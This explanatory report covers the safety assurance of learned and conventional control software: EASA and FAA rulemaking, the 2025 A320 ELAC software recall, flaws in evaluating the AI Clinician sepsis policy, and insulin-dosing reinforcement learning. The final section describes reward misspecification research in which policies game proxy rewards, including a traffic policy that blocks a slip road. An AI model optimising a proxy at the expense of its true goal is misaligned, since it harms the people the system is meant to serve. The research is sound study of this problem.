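In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Its developers usually have no list of correct actions to check its choices against. Its training data come from its own attempts, often in a simulator, so a fault in the simulator can shape everything it learns, as happened with Feldt's braking programs. Controls on how people collect and label data do little to prevent this.

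EASA's proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026, covers reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA (2026) says the human user might be elsewhere or absent in some of these operations. That would remove the overseer on whom Level 2 depends. The paper is guidance to prepare for later rules, and EASA took comments on it until 12 August.

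The draft rules are further along but not in force. Ryan reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its replies by September. A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas such as aircraft design and air traffic management, but it had not appeared by September either.

Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists Amazon, Boeing, Thales, the simulator maker CAE and the FAA in the group that developed the first proposal. The companies know what evidence they can realistically produce, but they have an interest in keeping the requirements light.

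One objection to such rules is that they could delay AI that would make flying safer. EASA accepts that some applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, and replies that the evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. For example, a company may not need to qualify an AI tool if something else fully and independently checks its output. This is a reasonable answer if the check really is independent, but an engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written results a day may soon stop checking them properly.

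The FAA is likewise adapting its existing principles. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Regulators need such a standard because general rules about trustworthy AI do not specify which tests engineers should run.

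### The A320 that pitched down

The software behind the A320 recall was conventional. The pilot's stick in an A320 sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Two of these computers, the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), control the elevators.

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the path after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

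Early reports disagreed about the injuries. Kammel and Philip (2025), in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*, wrote that nobody was hurt. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that 15 people went to hospital, while AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reported that the NTSB first counted 10 injured. The NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026, reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), gives 22 minor injuries among the 124 people on board. This is the best figure because investigators had three months to check it. The 15 hospital cases could be among the 22.

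JetBlue's technicians traced the event to the second ELAC and replaced that computer. The system then passed its tests, and the aircraft returned to service. But if the software was at fault, a new computer running the same software would have the same weakness, and so would thousands of other aircraft.

Airbus reached that conclusion four weeks later. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert to airlines dated 28 November, reported a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, an affected ELAC could move the elevators enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the problem, so Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous one, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day.

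### How software tolerates a flipped bit

A computer stores numbers as bits, each 0 or 1. A high-energy particle can flip a bit without damaging the hardware. Engineers call this a single-event upset. Suppose a computer stores an elevator command of 1 degree as 100 hundredths of a degree, or 0000000001100100 in binary. If a particle flips the bit worth 2,048, the number becomes 2,148 and the command becomes 21.48 degrees.

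Daniels (2026) explains the usual defences against flipped bits in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*. Airliners often have memory that detects and corrects them, but it does not protect numbers held inside the processor. The main protection is to have several channels make the same calculation. With three channels, a voter can reject one that disagrees with the other two.

Software can add another layer. Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, worked on the A380's landing gear, where the team stored three copies of all critical data and inverted every bit in one of them. For the number 5, using eight bits, the copies would be

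- 00000101
- 00000101
- 11111010 (inverted)

The program stores three copies of the value, one with its bits inverted, and turns that copy back before comparing them. If one copy changes, the other two still agree, and the program restores the correct value. If a fault sets all three to zero, two read as 0 but the inverted one reads as 255, so the program can detect the error.

The effect of a wrong value also depends on how the program uses it. If the program recalculates a command from fresh measurements 25 times a second, a wrong value lasts for 0.04 seconds and the elevator barely moves. A program that keeps the old value and only adds small corrections could hold the error for much longer. An update with no mistake in its logic can therefore make a computer more fragile, for example by adding an important stored number without protecting it. Ordinary tests might never reveal this weakness,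 because the memory nearly always holds what the program put there during a test, so engineers have to flip bits deliberately to find it.

Daniels suspects that something like this happened with L104. He guesses that a new function used data that the software did not protect, and that the other channel did not check the function. The list of affected aircraft fits this guess. It included older A320s with L104 only if they had upturned wingtips or a function that reduces loads on the wing. The weakness may therefore lie in a feature that other older A320s do not use, although Airbus has not said so.

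Regulators had known about this hazard for years, and EASA published guidance on it in 2018. Daniels (2025) first offered his guess in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Peter Ladkin wrote there that everyone was astonished that the makers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. He also passed on a statement from Thales, which makes the computer, that the company was not responsible for the software concerned.

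### Doubts about solar radiation

The evidence for a flipped bit is indirect. According to *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar research centre SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except radiation. That conclusion depends on Airbus having considered every plausible cause, and a flipped bit leaves no damage for investigators to find afterwards.

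SIDC doubts the solar part of the explanation because the Sun was not producing a burst of high-energy protons on 30 October. A cosmic ray from elsewhere in space is more plausible. If the fault needed a solar storm, airlines could have kept L104 and avoided flying high during storms. That restriction would give little protection against cosmic rays, which arrive all the time.

Flipped bits in memory are probably common. During a strong solar storm in November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude reached nearly ten times its normal level, and SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about 6 per hour per gigabyte. An aircraft with one megabyte of unprotected memory would then have an error about every 170 hours, and 6,000 such aircraft flying eight hours a day would have nearly 300 errors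 a day. Most aircraft systems must therefore tolerate these errors well.

Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, alleging that JetBlue already knew of problems with the computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports their lawyers' argument that French experts pointed to a switch from one ELAC to the other and did not list radiation as a likely cause. The French notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, says the event probably happened during a switchover, but it relies on preliminary information from the United States, so it is not an independent finding. A switchover is also compatible with radiation, because a computer corrupted by radiation could have caused the switch.

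Investigators have not determined the cause. The NTSB's preliminary report says only that Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. Investigators have examined the two ELACs at Thales and sent other components to their manufacturers. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls the ELAC's malfunction a possible factor and does not mention radiation.

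### Returning to an earlier version

Airlines did not have to wait for a final explanation. If the flaw came with L104, going back to the older version removes it, whether the trigger was a solar particle, a cosmic ray or something else in the new software. The main risk is that the fault lies in hardware or code that both versions share, in which case the older version would have it too.

The change was quick because L103+ already had approval and a record in service. Airbus estimated three hours of work per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated labour at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for the roughly 550 American aircraft that needed the change, excluding parts. Kammel and Philip's sources said that about 1,000 older aircraft needed new hardware, but most could load the old software from the cockpit. By 1 December, three days after the order,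 fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft were still waiting, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The 737 MAX had no earlier approved version of MCAS without the dangerous design, and its passengers waited twenty months for a new one.

Making the change legally binding also mattered. The recall fell on the Thanksgiving weekend, when grounding aircraft is expensive, and on Sunday afternoon JetBlue still had to modify 50 of its 150 affected aircraft. An airline with a full schedule might have put off a recommended change until the following week, but the directives barred it from carrying passengers on an affected aircraft until it had made the change. US law normally requires an agency to invite comments before it makes a rule, but the FAA used an exception for urgent cases and invited them afterwards.

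Recalling the software after one mild event was reasonable. Suppose L104 had flown 10 million hours and caused one sudden dive. To stay within the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, no more than one such dive in 100 could destroy an aircraft, and nobody had evidence that the risk was that low. The recall required only three hours of work per aircraft. The delay before it was the weaker part of the response, since aircraft flew with L104 for 29 days after the JetBlue event while Airbus looked for the cause.

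Airlines that went back from L104 to L103+ presumably lost some of the protection that L104 was meant to add, since Airbus had introduced it as part of a package called "Safety Beyond Standard". Going back also restores any faults that L104 had fixed. Airlines had to amend their flight manuals too, because pilots need to know which functions their aircraft has. EASA's July directive keeps L104 off the affected aircraft but lets airlines install later approved versions, so L103+ need not be permanent.

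A manufacturer could protect a learned model in the same way by keeping the previous set of numbers, and would not need to understand why the new set failed. The old model is a good fallback only if it has a substantial record of its own, and after a year of frequent retraining, the previous version might be only a week old. Medical regulators face a similar question when they approve plans for future updates to AI devices. A system that kept learning in flight would be even harder to recall, because each aircraft would have its own version, and the last tested version might be the one that left the factory.

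## Sepsis treatment: correcting a learned dosing policy before trials

When the A320 update failed, airlines could return to software with a safe record in service, but a new treatment policy for intensive care has no such record. Before a trial, its developers can only study records of patients whom doctors treated without it, and estimate what different doses would have done. Researchers used such records to find hazardous recommendations made by one policy, the AI Clinician, and retrained it to make fewer of them. The records are much less useful for judging whether the policy would save lives.

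Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids, which increase blood volume, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by tightening blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood. Too much fluid builds up in the tissues, and too much vasopressor can cause a stroke or a heart attack. Doctors disagree about the right doses, and the doses they give vary widely.

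### How the AI Clinician chose doses

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied reinforcement learning to the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston hospital:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour periods, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
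2. A clustering program sorted these periods into 750 groups of similar patients, called states.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, starting at zero, which gave 25 combinations.
4. From most of the records, they estimated how likely a patient in each state was to move to every other state after each combination.
5. They awarded 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and deducted 100 for a death. The computer then found the combination with the highest expected score in each state.

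ACAS X and the AI Clinician both use a Markov decision process. ACAS X's designers could use the physics of flight to predict where an aircraft would go next, but the AI Clinician's predictions were based entirely on what had happened to earlier patients.

The finished policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on the records of another 79,073 admissions, at 128 American hospitals. Doctors had given those patients vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have done so 30% of the time. The policy's estimated score was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give roughly the recommended doses, and it rose as doses went further above or below them. The developers concluded that the policy could improve survival but needed clinical trials.

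### Off-policy evaluation

The scores came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would perform from data collected under another. The usual method, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose treatment matched the new policy, particularly when that treatment was unusual. For each patient, the weight is

w = product over all periods of [probability that the new policy gives this dose ÷ probability that doctors give this dose]

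If the new policy recommends a single dose at each step, the numerator of each fraction is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise. One disagreement therefore reduces the patient's weight to zero.

Suppose ten patients each stay for three periods:

| Patient | Chance that doctors give the recommended dose in each period | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 8 |
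| C | 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 | 40 |
| The other seven | At least one dose differed from the recommendation | 0 |

Patients A and B survived. If C survived too, the new policy's weighted average score is 100, the best possible. If C died, the score is

(2 × 100 + 8 × 100 − 40 × 100)/50 = −60

Whether patient C lives or dies changes the estimate by 160 points. If three of the other seven died, the doctors' own score changes by only 20 points, from 40 with C alive to 20 with C dead.

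The AI Clinician's developers used this weighted version. The basic version divides by the number of patients, 10, instead of the total weight, 50, so it would give 500 or −300 here, even though a policy's score can only range from −100 to 100.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues found the same problems in real records. They trained a sepsis policy on the same Boston database, also with 750 states and 25 dose combinations. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight. Those 25 stayed an average of 3.7 periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because a long stay gives the doctor and the policy more chances to disagree. If they agree 70% of the time, they will agree throughout only about 1% of 13-period stays.

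By the rule of three, even if all 25 patients had survived, that would show only that mortality was probably below 12%. This bound also assumes that the 25 had equal weights and were typical patients, and neither was true. A policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice did little better, with 167 matching patients.

The alternative is to use the learned model to simulate what would happen to each patient. This avoids the weights but depends on the model being right. In the work by Gottesman and colleagues, later rewards counted for less, so a score of 50 already meant that nobody died, yet the simulated estimates reached 70.

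### Why treatment can look harmful

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often. This is called confounding, and it can make a useful drug look dangerous.

Suppose a drug cuts mortality from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones. About 33 of the 90 treated patients die (36%), compared with 19 of the 110 untreated patients (17%). Mortality is about twice as high among treated patients, even though the drug helps both groups.

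An analyst who knows which cases were severe can compare patients who were similarly ill. But a doctor may have judged severity from something nobody recorded, such as how the patient looked. No statistical test can confirm that the records contain every such factor.

Policies trained by Gottesman and colleagues tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while the records contained almost no similar patients who had gone without it. The algorithm therefore ranked minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, despite having almost no data on how such patients would fare with so little care.

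Confounding also undermines the finding that mortality was lowest when doctors gave the recommended dose. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern when they drew the same graph for their own policy, for one that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three graphs were indistinguishable. Most doses were small, so patients whose dose was far from any policy's recommendation had usually received a very large one, and such patients were usually very ill. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote the Gottesman paper, which appeared some months before the AI Clinician paper.

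The recommendations could also depend on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one with the best lower bound on its estimated score. Because the estimates are noisy, this tends to favour a version that scored well partly by chance. Testing that version on other hospitals' records guards against this problem, but not against confounding that affects both sets of records.

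### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the original results, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone had outscored the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They took this as a sign that either the model or the evaluation was wrong.

Researchers rebuilt the program using data from 5,366 patients and examined its advice for one of them. This patient's average blood pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period, but the rebuilt program advised no treatment.

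They also criticised the four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours if a doctor gives a vasopressor. The summary of that period might then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so a program could learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it. They thought the reward made this worse because it depended only on survival and gave no credit for restoring blood pressure.

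The developers replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), saying that the program was a proof of concept and far from ready to treat patients. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a small part of the data, only patients who had received both treatments, and their own model, so one patient's chart from that model could not show how the AI Clinician behaved. They accepted that four-hour periods were coarse, but called them a first compromise with the available data. They defended the survival reward by pointing to trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels reduced long-term survival.

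The reply answers well on the rebuilt program and the reward, but is less convincing about the evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the no-treatment policy scored well because only the healthiest patients, who had received neither treatment, counted towards its score. This confirms that the method can rank a plainly bad policy above the doctors. They argued that the same effect could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. But the few patients whose treatment matches a given policy can be unusual in other ways, such as having short stays.

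They also said that they had restricted the program to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, and in the other 237, 5% or fewer had. This restriction rules out treatments that nobody has tried but still allows recommendations based on a small minority of cases.

### Removing sudden changes in dose

Researchers can look for dangerous recommendations without knowing whether a policy saves lives. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) did this in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, for an earlier sepsis program that used a neural network and the same Boston database. Their team included two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers.

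The hazard analysis followed the hospital's procedure from screening a patient to setting the pump, and considered what would happen at each step if an action were missing, unnecessary, incorrect or late. It identified six hazards for vasopressors, including no drug, the wrong drug and a sudden change in dose, and concentrated on the last of these. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life measured in seconds or minutes, so a sharp cut in dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can make it dangerously high or disturb the heart's rhythm.

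The network chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The team counted a change of more than 0.75 between two consecutive periods as hazardous, which in practice meant jumping from zero to the top level or back. They then made two main changes:

- They told the network how the patient's dose had changed from the previous one, so that it could recognise a jump.
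- They added a penalty during training for any change above 0.75.

| Policy | Patients with at least one sudden change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
| Original network | 756 (35%) |
| Modified network | 170 (8%) |

The modified network made sudden changes in 78% fewer patients. Jia and colleagues judged that this met their requirement to be close to doctors' practice, which seems generous, since the rate was still nearly three times the doctors'. The threshold also misses some large cuts. Lowering the dose from 0.786 to 0.04 removes 95% of the drug, but the change of 0.746 is just within the limit. A network could therefore do better on this measure by cutting doses to the level just above zero instead of to zero. The team could check for this by counting large changes at several thresholds.

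Their analysis also covered protections outside the network. Pump alarms can reveal a blocked line, and nurses can question an order. The doctor writes down a dose before seeing the network's recommendation, then makes the final decision. Writing the dose down first lets researchers measure how much the network influences the doctor, and gives the doctor an independent opinion to compare with the recommendation.

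### Four hazards and a new reward

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, carried out a similar analysis of the AI Clinician itself, together with several of its developers. Expert clinicians helped to define four hazards, covering too much and too little of each treatment. The team then counted how often doctors had made these choices in 984,269 recorded decisions. (Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much blood the patient has in circulation.)

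| Hazard | Decisions where it could arise | Doctors made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and almost no fluid, with average blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. The highest vasopressor dose, with average blood pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. No fluid, with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. The highest fluid dose, with adequate blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

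For A, B and D, the original AI Clinician recommended the hazardous choice less often than doctors made it. The difference for C could have been due to chance.

The team then changed the reward and retrained the program. The new reward kept the points for survival or death and deducted 30 points every time a decision met one of the four definitions. They found this figure by trial and error.

| Policy | Hazardous decisions, out of 984,269 | Change from doctors |
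|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 (2.2%) | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 (2.0%) | 7% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 (1.9%) | 12% fewer |

This improvement is modest, and the retrained program can still recommend a hazardous dose if the predicted gain is larger than the 30-point penalty. Survival and death are 200 points apart in the original reward, so the penalty equals about 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. Banning the four hazardous choices would have eliminated these recommendations, including in cases where such a choice was right.

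Some of the doctors' "hazardous" choices were probably right. A doctor may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. When doctors left low blood pressure untreated, the patient's organs were usually working fairly well. The team tried to exclude patients who were no longer receiving active treatment, but expected that some dying patients remained in the data. The true number of errors is therefore uncertain for the doctors and for both versions of the program.

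Festor and colleagues also reported that the safer program kept nearly all of the original's estimated value, scoring 90 compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. These numbers are hard to believe as forecasts of patient outcomes. If the scale still ran from −100 to 100, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, and a score of 0 would mean that half the patients died. But about 19% of the Boston patients in the original study had died within 90 days. The estimates are therefore poor evidence that the program became safer without becoming less effective.

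### Why fewer hazards may not mean fewer deaths

Festor and colleagues did not estimate whether avoiding the four hazards would improve survival, because this would have required another off-policy evaluation. Their count also does not cover closed-loop use, in which the program's doses would affect the patient's later states. The program made recommendations from recorded states that followed from the doctors' treatment. If it had set the doses from the start, patients would have reached different states and perhaps faced different hazards. Jia and colleagues also tested their network on recorded patients, so their figures have the same limitation.

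The records may also contain too little information about which dose is better. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) tested this in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, using 33,779 patients from two databases. They trained neural networks to predict how ill each patient would be 6, 12 and 18 hours later, with and without information about the treatment given in between. Adding the treatment information barely improved the predictions. The predictions were almost as accurate when the researchers shuffled the doses between patients or set them all to zero.

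Park and colleagues could not predict the doctors' doses accurately either, so doctors did vary their doses among similar patients. Identical treatment therefore doesn't explain why the study found no effect. Park and colleagues suggest that the doses varied too little to change outcomes measurably, or that the differences between patients came mostly from unrecorded factors and chance. They acknowledge that a better model might find an effect. Still, their result makes very large claims from the same kind of data harder to accept. For example, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which studied how clinicians responded to the AI Clinician's advice, cites an estimate that such programs could cut mortality from about 13% to 5%.

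A randomised trial of another hospital program, an alert for acute kidney injury, gives a more direct reason for caution. Festor and colleagues note that the trial found possible harm in some settings.

### Doctors as the safeguard

The AI Clinician's developers intended it to advise doctors, who would act as the safeguard. Researchers at Imperial College London tested how well this might work in a mock intensive-care unit with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, paper charts and a team member playing the nurse.

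Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI, and prescribed again. The doctor also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as nearly stopping the vasopressor for a patient in severe shock.

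| | Safe recommendations (152) | Unsafe recommendations (76) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor would stop it or ask for a senior or second opinion | | 92% |

The doctors' decisions alone would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, or about 6 if every request for another opinion had led to a rejection. For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse argued against the doctor's decision up to three times, and two junior doctors who had meant to stop the recommendation gave in.

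Doctors are thus a useful but imperfect safeguard. If 2% of a program's recommendations are hazardous, about the rate for the retrained AI Clinician, and doctors miss 17% of those, about one recommendation in 300 would be hazardous and go ahead. A 72-hour stay with a decision every four hours has 18 decisions, so about one patient in 17 would receive at least one hazardous dose. Not every such dose would injure the patient, but the rate is far too high for doctors to be the only protection.

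The real rate could be better or worse. The unsafe advice in the experiment was extreme, and smaller errors would be harder to spot. The doctors also had reason to be suspicious, because a third of the recommendations were unsafe and they knew that nobody had tested the AI on real patients. After months of mostly sensible advice, they might check less carefully. On the other hand, a doctor treating a real patient can watch how the patient responds and change the dose within minutes.

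The doctor and the program may also err in the same cases. In the Boston records, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated about half the time. If a program advised leaving it untreated, the doctors most likely to accept that advice would be those who would have done so anyway. As with two programs written for the same braking job, multiplying the two error rates would then make the combination look much safer than it is.

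Explanations did not obviously help the doctors. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 19 of them, who looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at its explanations or return more often to the patient's charts and monitor. The sample is small, and a doctor who has just read the chart may not need to look again. Still, the finding gives little support for relying on explanations to expose bad advice.

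Stopping 29% of the safe recommendations also has a drawback. If 2% of recommendations were hazardous, only about 17 of every 300 that doctors stopped would be hazardous. A program can improve on doctors only by sometimes recommending what they would not have done, and doctors who reject unfamiliar advice will block some improvements along with the errors. The experiment could not measure this loss because nobody knew the best dose for any patient.

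### Constraints, filters and better rewards

Later research has tried to build more of the protection into the program. Learned policies tend to prefer treatments with little or no record. Earlier methods discouraged unfamiliar doses, but a series of familiar doses can still bring a patient into a condition that the records hardly cover. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first learns which combinations of patient condition and treatment the records cover. It then looks for the best policy that rarely leads patients outside those combinations and keeps the expected penalty for breaching set physiological limits below a maximum.

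The authors prove that, under their assumptions, a policy that meets these constraints will probably stay within the boundary. The proof does not address confounding, which can make even a common treatment look better or worse in the records than it is. They estimate that their policy would reduce mortality by 78% compared with doctors' decisions. That estimate comes from old records, and the findings of Park and colleagues give good reason to doubt it.

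In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) add a filter that checks each dose against four rules based on international sepsis guidelines before the program gives it, a form of run-time assurance. They tested the program on simulated patients derived from the Boston records. After training with penalties for breaking the rules, the program still broke them in 22.9% of cases. The filter reduced this to 0.4%.

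This suggests that checking the output works much better than penalising errors in training, at least for rules that a computer can test. The filter changed about 21% of the program's decisions, so doctors would receive a mixture of learned advice and guideline rules. The filter also gives a weaker guarantee than an aircraft monitor such as Auto GCAS, which checks whether a known recovery will still work. The sepsis filter checks only whether a dose follows the guidelines, and a patient given such a dose can still die.

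Other researchers are changing the reward. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an organ failure score, which gives the program feedback throughout the stay instead of only at the end. This makes it easier to tell which dose helped, but brings back the risk Komorowski and colleagues described, that the program improves the measurements without improving survival. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) instead derives the reward from clinical notes. It compares policies trained with the same algorithm and settings, so that differences would come from the reward alone.

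*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) estimates the whole range of results a policy might produce, not just the average. This could reveal a policy that helps most patients slightly but harms a few badly. However, its sepsis test again uses the Boston database, which covers care from 2001 to 2012. About 10% of the patients in that test died, compared with 21% in the work by Gottesman and colleagues, who used the same database but counted deaths within 90 days. Estimates from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even when the source data are identical.

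### What a trial would need

Jia and colleagues describe a "silent mode" that would come before a trial. The program runs on data from live patients, but nobody acts on its advice. This would show how often it recommends hazardous doses. It would also expose a weakness in the original AI Clinician study, where the program sometimes had laboratory results that would not yet have reached the doctor. A silent run cannot measure whether the program's doses benefit patients, because they still receive the doctors' doses.

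A randomised trial can test whether the program's advice helps patients, because chance decides which patients the program advises on, so the two groups should be similar even in ways nobody recorded. Jia and colleagues mention a randomised trial of a program that predicts severe sepsis, in which patients in the program's group had shorter stays and fewer of them died in hospital. That program warned doctors about sepsis and did not choose doses, but the trial shows that such a test is practical.

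A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller benefit. Suppose 20% of patients die under ordinary care. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group. To detect a fall to 15%, it needs about 900 in each group. If a program really cut deaths by 78%, to 4.4%, about 65 in each group would be enough.

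## Automated insulin delivery: reward errors in simulation and limits in real pumps

A doctor decides whether to follow advice from the AI Clinician, a sepsis program, but an automated insulin pump gives doses directly, often every five minutes and while its user is asleep. More of the pump's safeguards therefore have to be automatic.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Without enough insulin, glucose rises and acids can build up in the blood, a dangerous condition called ketoacidosis. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too low, which can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and death. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

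### Why overdosing is easy

An automated system has three parts:

1. A sensor on the arm or abdomen measures glucose in the fluid around the cells.
2. An algorithm predicts where glucose is heading and chooses a dose.
3. A pump delivers the insulin under the skin. It gives a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals or high readings.

Both the glucose reading and the insulin's effect are delayed in this loop. WTOP's *What you should know about wearable glucose monitors in wake of recall* (2026) reports that a sensor can lag up to 15 minutes behind a finger-stick test, which measures glucose directly in the blood. Injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours.

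Suppose a person's glucose is 230 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose by 40. The right dose is 3 units. Half an hour later, glucose has fallen only to 210. An algorithm that used only this reading would give another 2.5 units. Together, the two doses could lower glucose by 220, to a lethal 10 mg/dL. A safer algorithm also tracks "insulin on board", the insulin that has not yet acted. It gives nothing more, because 2.5 units of the first dose have yet to act and that is all the person needs.

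### Health and cost as competing rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used simulated patients to study how a learned insulin-dosing policy can optimise for the wrong goal. They trained policies by reinforcement learning. Every five minutes, the policy received the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, then chose the next dose. They distinguished the proxy reward, which the policy learns to maximise, from the true reward, which represents what the designer or patient wants.

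The proxy reward measured the patient's risk of a dangerous episode of low glucose. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and emergency visits, because a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest plan to the safest one. Larger neural networks learned policies that reduced the health risk further but used more insulin, and the total cost rose.

Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. If a policy gave 4 extra units a day, the extra insulin would cost about $470 a year, and the policy would have to prevent one visit roughly every three years to break even.

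This is a weak example of a dangerous policy, since the larger networks did better on the medical measure. The cost calculation also does not count the suffering or possible death that an episode can cause. The example does show that a more capable policy can do worse on a goal that its reward leaves out. The change was gradual here, but in the team's traffic simulation larger networks abruptly began to block a slip road to keep the motorway moving.

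In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) swapped the two roles, which made the error much more dangerous. Health became the true reward, and the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy trained only on this proxy did about eight times worse on the health measure than a conventional policy.

### Penalising departure from a trusted policy

The correction they tested starts from a trusted policy, one that already performs acceptably. They used a network trained to copy a standard controller, which calculates each dose from the current glucose error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

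A designer may choose a flawed proxy because it tracks the true goal under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this relationship can break down when a policy reaches conditions that the trusted policy rarely produces. They therefore trained the new policy to maximise

proxy reward − λ√χ²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² ("chi-squared") measures how differently the two policies behave. If the new policy spends a share *p* of its time in some situation and the trusted policy spends a share *q*, then

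χ² = Σ(p²/q) − 1

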